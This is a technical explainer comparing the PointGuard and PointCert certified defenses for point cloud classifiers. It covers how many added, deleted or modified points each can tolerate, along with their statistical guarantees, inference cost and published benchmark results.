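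Sorting would not be safe for point clouds, because a new point at the front of a sorted cloud would push all the others into neighbouring buckets, just as deleting the first point in a file would. Levine and Feizi could use sorting because the attacker in that experiment changed only the labels, not the images.

MD5 is no longer secure for some purposes, because an attacker can easily construct two different inputs with the same output. A 2011 notice from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, rules out MD5 for digital signatures but states that replacing it for other uses is not urgent. This weakness doesn't affect PointCert, because two points with the same MD5 output go into the same bucket, and each bucket holds about 25 points anyway.

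### An attacker who knows the hash

An attacker who knows the hash function can choose the bucket for each new point. Suppose the file gives coordinates to six decimal places. Varying the last two digits of each coordinate yields a million versions of the same point, all within 0.0001 of one another along each axis. Each version has a one in 400 chance of landing in the desired bucket, so the search takes about 400 attempts on average, which is almost no work for a computer. The attacker can therefore put each added point into a different bucket that voted for the winner.

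The guarantee is the same whether or not the attacker knows the hash function, because the proof assumes that every change affects as many buckets as possible and that all of those buckets voted for the winner. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody make a corresponding distinction for training sets, between attackers who know the random choices made in training and weaker ones who don't. Their certificates, which also come from voting over hashed subsets, hold against the stronger attackers.

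A secret hash would still make attacks less efficient. If 145 added points fell into buckets at random, some would share a bucket, so on average they would reach only about 122 of the 400 buckets, and some of those would already be voting against chair. Even if every bucket that received a new point voted for stool, the attacker would need about 218 added points on average to bring stool level with chair, compared with 146 when the hash is known. Someone who tampers with the physical object is in much the same position, because the scanner's noise determines the last digits of each coordinate. But these figures are averages, and a certificate has to hold in every case.

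### One exact set of coordinates

Because MD5 gives unrelated outputs for similar strings, a point that moves by a millionth of a unit has only a one in 400 chance of staying in its bucket. Shifting, rotating or rescanning an object therefore reassigns almost all the points, even if the new cloud looks identical. Rounding the coordinates can do the same, as can writing "0.50" instead of "0.5", unless the software first converts all numbers to a standard format. Zhou, Wang and Chen (2026) describe this problem for spatial and random groupings in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, noting that a minor displacement can abruptly move a point to another subset. They conclude that neither PointGuard nor PointCert can certify small shifts of the whole cloud.

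The shifted cloud would usually keep its label, because its new buckets are also scattered samples of the same shape, but its vote count would change. If the buckets voted independently with the same probabilities as before, the gap of 290 votes would typically vary by about 13 between assignments, and the budget for added points by about six. A cloud with a narrow margin could therefore change its label after a harmless shift.

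PointGuard is less sensitive in this respect because it doesn't use the coordinates to choose its subsets. The method of Schuchardt and Günnemann, which can extend PointGuard's certificate to rotated clouds, would not work for PointCert, because the rotated points would go into different buckets even if rotation didn't affect the base classifier.

Rounding every point to a coarse grid before hashing would only partly solve this problem. The network would also have to receive the rounded coordinates, since otherwise every bucket would still change slightly. Movements within a grid cell would then have no effect, but points near the edge of a cell could still cross into the next one. If the whole cloud shifted along each axis by 1% of a cell's width, about 3% of the points would cross an edge, or roughly 300 out of 10,000. This is far more than the 72 modified points that the example can tolerate.

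Aligning or rescaling the cloud before hashing can invalidate the certificate. Software often centres a cloud and scales it to a standard size, using the positions of all its points. If this happens after an attack but before hashing, one distant added point can change the scale, which changes every other point's coordinates and bucket. The certificate relies on an impact factor of 1, which would no longer hold. Levine and Feizi found a similar flaw in code they had adopted for their experiments, which normalized each training subset with constants computed from the whole training set. They fixed it by computing the constants separately for each subset. The same fix works for PointCert if the software hashes the coordinates as received, then centres and scales each bucket separately.

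## Which method tolerates more points when the subsets are equally large?

The budgets in the last two sections are not comparable because the examples used clouds and subsets of different sizes. A fair comparison needs the same cloud, the same margin and subsets of the same size. If a hash function divides n points among m buckets, the average bucket has n/m points, so PointGuard should draw subsets of k = n/m points. For a cloud of 2,048 points and 128 buckets, that means subsets of 16 points.

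### The share of subsets that contain a point

In experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that PointCert performed better than PointGuard. They attribute this to the fact that a changed point "impacts multiple subsampled point clouds" in PointGuard but at most one or two buckets in PointCert. This is true, but a vote depends on the share of subsets a point can affect, not the number.

A given point is in C(n−1,k−1) of the C(n,k) possible random subsets, a share of k/n, and in one of the m buckets, a share of 1/m. These shares are equal when k = n/m, and in the example both are 1/128. If PointGuard samples 10,000 subsets, about 78 of them will contain the point, which is about the same share of the votes as one bucket out of 128.

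In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues were explaining, each cloud had about 10,000 points. PointGuard's random subsets had 256 points each and the buckets had about 25, so a point was in about 2.56% of the random subsets and 0.25% of the buckets. This tenfold difference came from the subset sizes and would disappear if PointGuard also used 25 points.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, make the same observation about training sets. They compare classifiers trained on disjoint subsets with a larger number trained on overlapping ones. For example, one classifier out of 50 might use a given training example in the disjoint design, and 32 out of 1,600 in the overlapping design, which is 2% in both cases. They prove that for the same overall vote shares, the overlapping design's guarantee is at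 least as strong.

The argument from numbers does hold when the random subsets are few, fixed and known to the attacker. Chen and colleagues tested this with 60,000 training images and 50 subsets, each containing a fiftieth of the data. An image was in one random subset on average, but by chance a few dozen images would be in six or seven, and an attacker can pick those. When the attacker could pick five images, none of the 10,000 test predictions were certified with random subsets, while over 9,300 were certified with hashed subsets. Fixing PointGuard's random seed is worse because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a single added point can then influence every subset, presumably by changing the list the generator draws from. PointGuard's own certificate avoids both problems because it concerns the vote over all possible subsets, in which every point appears equally often.

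### The budgets side by side

Suppose 115 of the 128 buckets vote "chair" and 13 vote "stool", and chair wins ties. The margin is 102/128, or 0.797. If random subsets of 16 points give the same margin, the formulas of Liu and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues lead to these budgets:

| The attacker only | Random subsets of 16 | 128 buckets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| modifies points | 63 | 25 | 2.5 |
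| adds points | 76 | 51 | 1.5 |
| deletes points | 193 | 51 | 3.8 |

(At a margin of exactly 0.8, the random budgets are the 64, 76 and 195 calculated earlier. If stool won ties, the hashed budgets for additions and deletions would be 50.)

Random subsampling (PointGuard) tolerates more changed points than hashed partitioning (PointCert) for every kind of change and for mixed attacks, where the limits are again 63 and 25. This is because the methods differ in how much each changed point can reduce the margin. In PointCert the maximum reduction is the same for every point, but in PointGuard it depends on how many points the attacker has already changed.

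| Largest possible loss of margin | Random, first point | Random, last certified point | Hashed, every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified | 1.56% | 0.98% | 3.13% |
| Added | 0.79% | 1.35% | 1.56% |
| Deleted | 0.78% | 0.18% | 1.56% |

Tolerating the first changed point requires about twice the vote margin with hashing as with random subsampling, whichever kind of change the attacker makes. The reason differs between modified points and added or deleted ones.

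### Why a modified point costs twice as much

In PointGuard, a modified point replaces the original in the same subsets. At worst, 1/128 of the votes switch from chair to stool, which reduces the margin by 2/128.

In PointCert the point usually moves to another bucket, so two votes can switch and the margin can fall by 4/128.

A modified point can affect two votes because PointCert hashes the coordinates, not because the subsets are disjoint. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides the features of an input, such as the pixels of an image, among separate classifiers. A pixel has a fixed position, so it stays with the same classifier when its colour changes, and each modified pixel affects at most one vote. With 128 classifiers and a vote of 115 to 13, their theorem would certify 51 modified pixels rather than 25. The points in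 a cloud have no fixed positions, so PointCert cannot assign them this way.

PointCert's disadvantage is also smaller if we count each modification as two changes, as in the distance that Levine and Feizi use for training sets. One budget then covers every kind of attack. It is 51 for hashing and 76 for random subsampling, whose worst case under this count is an attack that only adds points. Random subsampling's budget is therefore 1.5 times as large as hashing's, instead of 2.5 times.

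### Why added and deleted points cost twice as much

In PointGuard, an added point leaves the existing subsets intact, so it can only add votes for stool, and a deleted point can only remove votes for chair. In PointCert, adding or deleting a point changes an existing bucket, whose vote can switch from chair to stool. The margin then falls by two votes instead of one.

### What changes when there are several points

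In PointGuard, each additional modified point affects fewer new votes because the subsets overlap. Many subsets contain two or more of the modified points, but each subset contributes only one vote. For example, each point is in 1/128 of the subsets, so 63 modified points would appear in 49% of the subsets if no subset contained more than one, but they appear in only 39.5%.

An attacker cannot avoid this overlap in PointGuard because all possible subsets count, so any 51 points affect the same share of them, 33.3%. In PointCert, an attacker can choose 51 points from 51 different buckets and affect 39.8% of the buckets. Points picked at random would sometimes share a bucket and would affect about 42 buckets on average, or 33%. Random subsampling helps here by preventing the attacker from spreading the changes more evenly than chance would.

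Overlap reduces the number of added points PointGuard can tolerate, because each new point creates more subsets than the last. The effect per point stays below PointCert's 1.56%, but it grows with each addition, which is why the ratio in the table is only 1.5 for additions.

Overlap affects deletions most, because deleting the first 192 points already removes most of the subsets that contain the 193rd.

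### The ceilings

No margin can exceed 1, so each method has a largest possible budget for a given subset size. For PointGuard, the earlier closed formulas for sampling with replacement approximate this maximum well. With a unanimous vote, they give n·(1 − 2^(−1/k)) modified points or n·(2^(1/k) − 1) added points. Unless the subsets are very small, both are close to n·ln 2/k, or about 0.69·n/k. In the example, this is about 89, and the exact values are 86 modified points and 90 added points.

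PointCert can certify robustness to at most 0.5m added or deleted points, or 0.25m modified points, where m is the number of buckets. A unanimous vote gives a gap of m votes, which each added or deleted point can narrow by two and each modified point by four. With 128 buckets, the limits are 64 and 32 points.

Since n/k = m, we can compare the coefficients directly. PointGuard's is 0.69 for both modified and added points, while PointCert's is 0.25 for modified points and 0.5 for added points. PointGuard therefore tolerates about 2.8 times as many modified points and 1.4 times as many added points. The difference between 0.69 and 0.5 comes from the overlap. In PointCert, an attacker can affect half the buckets by putting one new point in each, an average of 0.5 per bucket. To affect half of PointGuard's subsets, the attacker has to modify an average of 0.69 points per subset, because some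 subsets contain several modified points and half contain none.

Deletion has no comparable ceiling in PointGuard, where a unanimous label survives until fewer than k points remain.

Between a narrow vote and a unanimous one, the budgets for the same cloud are as follows, with PointGuard's first in each pair:

| Margin | Modified | Added | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 and 8 | 28 and 16 | 36 and 16 |
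| 0.50 | 36 and 16 | 52 and 32 | 86 and 32 |
| 0.75 | 59 and 24 | 72 and 48 | 169 and 48 |
| 1.00 | 86 and 32 | 90 and 64 | 2,032 and 64 |

When the margin is narrow, all the ratios are close to two, the factor for a single point. As the margin grows, PointGuard's advantage increases for modifications and deletions and shrinks for additions, but it never disappears.

### How much depends on the assumptions

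The comparison assumes that both methods produce the same margin. There is reason to expect roughly equal margins because MD5 scatters points as if at random. A bucket that happens to contain 16 points therefore resembles a random subset of 16, and a network should label both about equally well. But bucket sizes vary, typically from about 7 to 27 points in this example, which probably reduces PointCert's margin slightly. Experiments are needed to measure how well the base classifiers label small subsets in practice.

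PointGuard could match PointCert's budgets with a much smaller margin. At a margin of 0.797, PointCert certifies 25 modified points, and PointGuard needs a margin of about 0.36 to match that, or a vote of 68% to 32%. It needs about 0.49 to match PointCert's 51 added points and 0.34 to match its 51 deleted points. Even if PointCert's vote were unanimous, PointGuard would certify more modified points than PointCert with a margin of 0.46.

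The calculation also assumes exact vote shares. PointCert has them, but PointGuard must allow for error in its estimates, which lowers its budgets somewhat.

This comparison uses equal subset sizes, but neither method requires them. PointCert could certify 63 modified points at the same margin if it used about 317 buckets, but each would then contain only six or seven points. PointGuard could use subsets of 40 points and still certify 25 modifications. PointGuard can therefore give the base classifier about two and a half times as many points while certifying the same number of modifications. The advantage is smaller for added points. To certify 51 additions, PointGuard could use subsets of 23 points, compared with 16 for PointCert.

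## What does a probabilistic guarantee mean, and how many inference passes does each method need?

The comparison at equal subset size assumed that PointGuard's vote shares were known exactly, but a defender cannot compute them in practice. A cloud of 2,048 points already has about 1.4 billion subsets of three points, so an exact count is feasible only for subsets too small to show a shape. PointGuard has to estimate the shares from a random sample of subsets, so its certificate holds only with high probability.

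### From sampled votes to a budget

Liu and colleagues draw N random subsets, 10,000 by default, and run the base classifier once on each, which takes N inference passes. The label with the most votes becomes the prediction. The certificate needs a lower bound on the winner's true share of the votes and an upper bound on the runner-up's, both computed with a method Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

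If the winner's true share is p, its number of votes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. If it received N₁ votes, the lower bound on p is the value at which N₁ or more votes would have probability α/c, where α is the error probability and c is the number of labels. For a rival with N₂ votes, the upper bound is the share at which N₂ or fewer votes would have that probability. PointGuard computes one bound per label and splits α equally among them, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α. The runner-up's share also can't exceed one minus the winner's lower bound, so PointGuard uses the smaller of the two limits.

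(The upper bound printed in the *PointGuard* paper differs slightly from the standard one and gives the value for a label with one vote fewer. With 10,000 votes this hardly matters. The calculations below use the standard bound.)

When all N votes agree, the lower bound has a simple form:

p = (α/c)^(1/N).

With 40 labels, 10,000 votes and α = 0.0001, a label that wins every vote has a true share of at least 99.87%. If 9,000 votes go to chair and 1,000 to stool, chair's true share is at least 88.6% and stool's is at most 11.4%. The certificate then uses a margin of 0.771 instead of the observed 0.8.

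PointGuard uses binary search to find the budget, which is the largest safe number of changed points. This works because the condition for safety gets harder to meet as more points change. For 2,048 points, the search needs about 11 steps and takes almost no time compared with the inference passes.

If the winner's lower bound isn't above the runner-up's upper bound, PointGuard abstains and returns neither a label nor a budget. When only two labels receive votes, this happens if the 10,000 votes split more evenly than about 5,230 to 4,770. PointCert never abstains, because it breaks ties using a fixed order of labels.

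Zhang and colleagues found that PointGuard's certified accuracy without an attack was much lower with very small subsets, and they attributed the drop to the sampling. But the sampling can explain only the failures where PointGuard abstains, when the two leading labels are within about 4.6 percentage points of each other. In the remaining failures, a wrong label must have won the vote, which suggests that the base classifier is the cause.

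### What the error probability covers

α limits the chance that the sampled subsets misrepresent the cloud badly enough for a bound to fail. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, describes this failure as overestimating the winning label's probability. The chance comes entirely from the defender's own draws. As long as the bounds hold, the certificate covers every attack within the budget, however rare or ingenious.

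PointGuard does better with fresh random subsets because its certificate concerns the vote over all possible subsets. Zhang and colleagues instead write that it does better because the worst case is unlikely and "can be tolerated within the error probability". That explanation would make α an allowance for attacks that happen to succeed, but the proof contains no such allowance.

The certificate guarantees that this complete vote gives the same label before and after an attack. A deployed system never computes the complete vote on the attacked cloud either. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that a defender has to estimate both the prediction and the certificate by sampling.

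This matters most when an attack modifies nearly as many points as the certificate allows. With exact shares of 90% and 10%, PointGuard certifies 64 modified points. Such an attack could, at worst, narrow the complete vote to 50.06% against 49.94%. The complete vote would still give the right label, but a sample of 10,000 votes would put the wrong label ahead about 45% of the time. The abstention rule prevents most of these errors, since PointGuard would almost always decline to answer.

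The budget estimated from a vote of 9,000 to 1,000 is a little smaller, at 61 points. After 61 modifications, the worst possible vote is about 51.5% to 48.5%, and PointGuard would still abstain more than nine times in ten. So an attacker who stays within the certified budget might be able to force an abstention, but not change the winner of the complete vote.

A defender who certifies the cloud as received needs only one estimate. If the certified budget for that cloud is large enough, the complete vote on the clean cloud must give the same label. The only random error comes from sampling the received cloud, and α bounds the probability that this sample is misleading.

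The draws must also be unpredictable, because α applies only to a cloud chosen without knowledge of which subsets the defender will draw. An attacker who could predict the subsets could prepare thousands of slightly different clouds, simulate the vote on each, and submit one for which the sample is unrepresentative. The defender can prevent this by drawing fresh subsets after the cloud arrives.

### Is one error in a thousand too many?

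Zhang and colleagues object to probabilistic guarantees in general. They write that a defense with an error probability of 0.001 gives an incorrect guarantee for one in 1,000 classifications on average, and that this is insufficient for systems that classify point clouds frequently. A car that identifies ten objects ten times a second makes 100 classifications a second, so at that error rate it could receive an incorrect guarantee every ten seconds.

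The figure is an upper limit, however, and the actual rate should be lower. Clopper–Pearson bounds are conservative, so they usually fail less often than α allows. Even when a bound fails, the budget may still be correct, because the certificate is calculated for a worst-case classifier that real networks are unlikely to match.

The default α in the *PointGuard* experiments is also 0.0001, a tenth of the rate in the objection. Zhang and colleagues used the same value when they ran PointGuard. The more important question is what it would take to make α small enough that the objection no longer matters.

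The formulas of Liu and colleagues give the following budgets for modified points when each cloud has 2,048 points, each subset has 16 points, and there are 40 labels. In the last column, all votes against the winner go to one rival label.

| Passes | α | Unanimous vote | 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| every subset | none | 86 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 86 | 61 |
| 10,000 | one in a billion | 85 | 59 |
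| 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 85 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 83 | 54 |
| 400 | 0.0001 | 78 | 47 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 59 | 29 |

Reducing α from one in ten thousand to one in a billion lowers the budget by one point when the vote is unanimous and by two when it is split. At 100 classifications a second, an α of one in a billion means at most one incorrect guarantee every 116 days on average. At 10⁻¹⁵, that becomes one every 300,000 years or so, and the budgets are still 85 and 58. At that level, hardware faults and flaws in the random number generator would be more pressing concerns, and hardware faults would affect PointCert too.

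Choosing a small α requires few extra passes because the uncertainty depends on α only through log(1/α). According to Voráček, the uncertainty is approximately proportional to the square root of log(1/α)/N for a split vote, and to log(1/α)/N itself for a nearly unanimous one. A small sample therefore reduces the budget more when the vote is split. With 400 passes, the unanimous vote loses 9% of its exact budget and the split vote loses 27%.

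When an estimate is wrong, the error is likely to be small. Suppose PointGuard certifies 86 modified points from 10,000 unanimous votes. If the exact vote shares supported only 84, the chance of getting 10,000 matching votes would be less than one in 10²⁷.

Liu and colleagues observed the same pattern on their test sets. Certified accuracy rose with α and N, but leveled off once both were large enough.

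Deleted points are an exception. A unanimous vote has a budget of 2,032 deleted points with exact shares, but only 634 with 10,000 sampled votes and α = 0.0001. This is because a unanimous sample can't rule out that 0.13% of all subsets vote for a rival. After 634 deletions, only 0.26% of the original subsets survive, so the dissenting subsets could make up half of those remaining. Lowering α to one in a billion reduces the budget to 577.

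Sharing α among all the labels has little effect here. For the split vote with 10,000 passes, PointGuard would still certify 61 points even if a single bound received all of α. Delattre and colleagues consider sharing α this way too conservative when there are many labels, as in image collections with 1,000 categories. They use a first batch of samples to sort the labels into three groups: the winner, the runner-up and everything else. If the third group has more votes than the runner-up, they split it. They then draw new samples for the bounds and divide α by the number of groups, which may be as small as three. For the split vote with 400 passes, using three groups would raise PointGuard's budget from 47 to about 50 points.

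### Why fixing the seed doesn't help

A computer draws "random" subsets with a generator that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a deterministic version of PointGuard with a fixed seed. The classifier votes over N particular subsets instead of sampling from all possible ones, so its vote counts are exact. The counting argument behind PointCert then gives a certificate with no error probability.

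Its certified accuracy was low because, as mentioned earlier, one added point can influence every subset in the worst case. This is probably because of how software selects the points. A typical random number generator produces a fraction between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies it by the number of points to get a position in the list. With 2,048 points, the fraction 0.9 selects position 1,843. If an attacker adds one point, the same fraction selects position 1,844.

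On average, about half the draws move to the next position. The chance that none of a subset's 16 draws moves is about one in 65,000, so nearly all of the 10,000 subsets change even if the new point goes at the end of the list. An attacker can also put the new point at the front, which shifts every original point. Either way, the new point may appear in only a few dozen subsets, but the others now contain different combinations of the original points. The base classifier has never labelled these combinations, so the proof must allow for the worst possible label on each one.

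Ordinary PointGuard avoids this problem because its certificate doesn't depend on which subsets a particular sample includes. The certificate for this way of choosing subsets therefore requires randomness. PointCert can do without randomness because a point's bucket depends only on the point's own coordinates.

### Passes, points and seconds

PointCert needs at most one pass per bucket, or 400 in its default setting. PointGuard's default is 10,000, which is 25 times as many. The number of points processed is another measure of the work, since PointNet computes most of its features for each point separately. For a cloud of 10,000 points, the workloads are:

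| | Passes | Points per pass | Points processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| PointCert, 400 buckets | 400 | about 25 | 10,000 |
| PointGuard, subsets of 16 | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |
| PointGuard, subsets of 256 | 10,000 | 256 | 2,560,000 |

PointCert processes each point once, as an undefended network does. PointGuard processes 16 times as many points with subsets of 16, and 256 times as many with subsets of 256, the size Zhang and colleagues chose for their main comparison.

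Neither measure fully captures the computation required. PointNet's last layers run once per pass regardless of the number of points, so many small passes take more computation than one large pass over the same points. DGCNN searches for each point's nearest neighbours, which favours small passes. Checking every pair takes 100 million comparisons for a whole cloud of 10,000 points, but only about 260,000 when the cloud is split into 400 buckets.

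Zhang and colleagues report that PointCert takes less than 0.51 seconds per cloud with 400 buckets, but they don't name the hardware. At that speed, it could classify about two clouds a second, far fewer than the 100 the car in the earlier example needs. Neither paper gives a running time for PointGuard. If PointGuard took as long per pass as PointCert, 10,000 passes would take about 13 seconds. If it took as long per point, they would take about 8 seconds with subsets of 16 points and over two minutes with subsets of 256. These estimates are rough because a graphics processor can run many small subsets at once, and the software for either method could probably be made faster.

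PointGuard doesn't have to use 10,000 passes. The previous section compared the two methods on a cloud of 2,048 points with a vote of 115 to 13, where PointCert used 128 buckets. We can repeat that comparison with sampled votes, again with 40 labels and α = 0.0001.

| The attacker only | PointGuard, exact shares | PointGuard, 10,000 passes | PointGuard, 128 passes | PointCert, 128 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
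| modifies points | 63 | 60 | 33 | 25 |
| adds points | 76 | 73 | 48 | 51 |
| deletes points | 193 | 178 | 77 | 51 |

With 10,000 passes, PointGuard keeps most of its advantage. In the last two columns, both methods make 128 passes and process 2,048 points in total. PointGuard still certifies more modified and deleted points than PointCert, but slightly fewer added ones. With so few votes, uncertainty about the vote shares reduces the margin by more than a third. PointCert doesn't have this uncertainty because its 128 votes are the complete vote.

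### Certifying with fewer passes

Most research on reducing the number of passes concerns images with added Gaussian noise. Some of the solutions also apply to PointGuard, because it involves the same statistical problem of estimating a label's share from a sample of votes.

The simplest way to use fewer passes is to accept a smaller certificate. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to a model that answers questions about images, to certify that its answers to harmful requests would stay harmless if someone altered the image. With 100 noisy copies of each image, the average certified distance was about half that with 10,000. PointGuard's budget for the split vote also falls by about half, from 61 points to 29.

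Seferis and colleagues also measured the time saved by processing copies together. On four graphics processors, up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as one copy. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds, and a thousand took about 38 seconds. Subsets of 16 points are much smaller than images, so PointGuard could probably process far more of them at once.

A defender can also stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear. This works best when the question is whether a cloud can withstand a particular number of changed points, not the maximum it can withstand. In the example with subsets of 16, if the defender decides in advance to draw 38 subsets and all of them agree, that certifies 30 modified points at α = 0.0001. Only 19 unanimous votes are needed to return a label rather than abstain.

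Checking the bounds after every vote and stopping once they are strong enough to certify the prediction would break the guarantee, because each check is another chance for a bound to fail. Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously at every stage of the sampling. One version updates the bounds only after 1, 2, 4, 8 votes and so on, and gives the kth check an error probability of α/(k(k+1)). These probabilities sum to at most α however long the sampling continues. With this rule, PointGuard would certify a prediction against 30 modified points after 64 unanimous votes. If the votes were divided, sampling would continue.

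In Voráček's experiments on small photographs, a second version based on a betting game needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether an image was robust at a certain distance, while an earlier adaptive method needed 1,976. At two larger distances, the betting version averaged 2,169 and 2,130 samples, and the earlier method averaged 3,593 and 4,623. Voráček presents the technique as a replacement for the estimation step in any defense of this kind, and nothing in PointGuard's proof prevents its use there.

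PointCert can also stop early, with no probability of error, once the winner's lead is so large that the remaining buckets can't change the answer. But this may avoid only a few inference passes. To certify 30 modified points with 128 buckets, PointCert would need 124 unanimous votes before it could stop, since 30 is close to its limit of 32.

Two methods from 2026 remove nearly all of the passes, but neither is easy to apply to point clouds. Lin and colleagues replace repeated passes over noisy images with one pass and a formula that approximates the noise's effect on the network's output. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. The formula assumes the network is nearly linear around the original image, which is reasonable for small amounts of noise. Reducing a cloud from 2,048 points to 16 is a much larger change, so PointGuard would need a different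 approximation.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly from the original image. On four image datasets, a single pass through this network certified almost as many images as 10,000 ordinary passes, with a difference of at most 0.84 percentage points. Two adaptive sampling methods needed 5,883 and 7,281 passes per image on one of the datasets. Training the second network takes a lot of compute, so the method uses less in total than 10,000 passes per image only after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 classifications.

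This approach could work with point subsets, because the second network only has to learn the vote shares. But its guarantee is weaker. PointGuard allowed an error probability of 0.0001, while Park and colleagues allowed 0.25 in their main experiments and also tested values down to 0.01. They correct the predicted shares using the network's errors on a separate set of images, and the correction is valid only if later inputs come from the same source. An attacked cloud doesn't meet this condition, since the attacker could choose points that fool the second network. The method is therefore better suited to certifying large collections of clean clouds than to checking a cloud that someone may have altered. PointGuard's sampling bounds hold for any cloud, as long as the defender draws the subsets independently.

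## How many points have been certified in published experiments?

Liu and colleagues tested PointGuard on ModelNet40, and Zhang and colleagues tested PointCert on the same dataset, but with a different number of points per cloud and a very different subset size. PointGuard's best-known result is 69.7% certified accuracy at 30 modified points. PointCert's is 79% at 50 points, where PointGuard scored 0.

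### PointGuard on clouds of 2,048 points

Liu and colleagues tested PointGuard with PointNet as the base classifier, drawing 10,000 random subsets of 16 points from each cloud and setting the error probability to 0.0001. At 30 modified points, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 69.7% and Gaussian smoothing's was 0%. An existing attack that modified 30 points reduced the accuracy of an undefended PointNet to 0%.

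Wrong certificates can hardly have inflated the figure, since the number expected among 2,468 test clouds, with an error probability of 0.0001 for each, is at most 0.25. The choice of test shapes matters more, because another sample of the same size could easily give a result one or two percentage points higher or lower.

For deleted points, Liu and colleagues compared PointGuard with DUP-Net, the defense that discards outlying points. They took DUP-Net's accuracies from the original DUP-Net paper.

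| Deleted points | PointGuard, certified | DUP-Net, under one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 57.7% |

DUP-Net's figures are higher, but they are upper bounds and PointGuard's are lower bounds. Under the worst possible deletion of 50 points, DUP-Net could be at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than PointGuard, and it could be far less accurate. With 150 points deleted, it could be at most 4.2 percentage points more accurate.

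We can also work backwards from these accuracies to the votes. PointGuard's certificate depends only on the margin, so a cloud's budget for deletions implies a minimum budget for every other kind of change. A cloud certified against 50 deletions must have a margin above 0.33, after the allowance for sampling error. That margin also certifies 22 modified points or 36 added ones. The same calculation for the other published results gives:

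| Certified accuracy, at least | Margin above | Deleted | Added | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.4% | 0.33 | 50 | 36 | 22 |
| 69.7% | 0.42 | 68 | 45 | 30 |
| 64.3% | 0.55 | 100 | 56 | 40 |
| 53.5% | 0.71 | 150 | 69 | 54 |

The second row is based on the published result for modified points, and the other rows are based on the results for deleted points. The two sets of results are consistent, since a straight line between the first and third rows predicts about 70% at 68 deletions. In the last row, PointGuard labelled more than half of the test clouds correctly and certified those labels against 54 modified points, which is 2.6% of the cloud.

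Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on ScanNet, with DGCNN as the base classifier. They describe the same pattern as on ModelNet40, but published the results only as curves, without stating the accuracies. PointGuard started slightly below the undefended network on untampered clouds. As the attacker added or modified more points, the undefended network's accuracy quickly fell to zero while PointGuard's certified accuracy stayed high. The curves for modified points extend to 100, but PointGuard's must reach zero by 87, because subsets of 16 can certify at most 86 modified points in a cloud of this size.

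### PointCert on clouds of 10,000 points

Zhang and colleagues divided all 10,000 points of each ModelNet40 cloud among 400 buckets. They trained PointNet on buckets from half the training shapes, about 4,900, and reserved the other half for a separate experiment on filling in sparse clouds. PointCert's certified accuracy was 79% with 50 points added, deleted or modified in any combination.

For a budget of 50 modified points, the winning label needs at least 200 more votes than the runner-up, or 201 if the runner-up would win a tie, because each modified point can narrow the lead by four votes. A vote of 300 to 100 would be enough, as would 240 to 40 with the other 120 votes spread over other labels. PointNet gave the correct label such a lead on 79% of the test shapes, although its input was only about 25 points at a time.

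The same lead certifies 100 points if the attacker only adds or only deletes points, so PointCert's certified accuracy at 100 added or deleted points must also be about 79%. It must fall to zero beyond 200 added or deleted points, or beyond 100 modified points, because those are the most that 400 buckets can certify.

PointCert's results were nearly the same when Zhang and colleagues replaced PointNet with DGCNN. They also tested PointCert on the two versions of ScanObjectNN, with 583 test objects averaging just under 10,000 points. Their supplement shows certified accuracy curves on these scans only for PointCert, so the published comparison with PointGuard uses only the computer-designed shapes of ModelNet40.

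### Why PointGuard scored zero

Both systems trade accuracy on untampered clouds for robustness, so a comparison has to hold either accuracy or robustness constant. Zhang and colleagues kept PointCert at 400 buckets and searched for the subset size that gave PointGuard similar accuracy on untampered clouds. They arrived at k = 256, ten times the average bucket size and 16 times the subset size Liu and colleagues had used.

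With that setting, PointGuard cannot certify 50 modified points on any cloud of 10,000 points, so it would have scored 0 at 50 points even with a perfect base classifier. If the attacker modifies 26 points, 49.1% of the subsets contain at least one of them. With 27 points the share is 50.4%, and the runner-up class could win with those subsets alone. The limit is therefore 26 modified points, even if all 10,000 sampled votes agree. The limit for added points is also 26.

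The limit is higher for deletion. With 10,000 unanimous votes, PointGuard could certify 227 deleted points at k = 256, more than PointCert's maximum of 200. But PointGuard would need a margin of 0.93 to certify 100 deletions, whereas PointCert needs only 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues also ran PointGuard with subsets of 32, 64 and 128 points, and plotted certified accuracy against the number of added points. The formulas give the following limits for these settings, again with 10,000 sampled votes and an error probability of 0.0001. The last column is the margin needed to certify 50 modified points.

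| | Points per vote | Most modified points | Most added points | Margin for 50 modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard | 32 | 213 | 218 | 0.30 |
| PointGuard | 64 | 106 | 108 | 0.55 |
| PointGuard | 128 | 53 | 53 | 0.95 |
| PointGuard | 256 | 26 | 26 | impossible |
| PointCert | about 25 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |

With subsets of 64 points, PointGuard needs about the same margin as PointCert, and its base classifier receives two and a half times as many points. With subsets of 32, it needs a much smaller margin. Zhang and colleagues confirm that PointGuard tolerated more points when the subsets were very small, but its clean accuracy was lower, as mentioned earlier.

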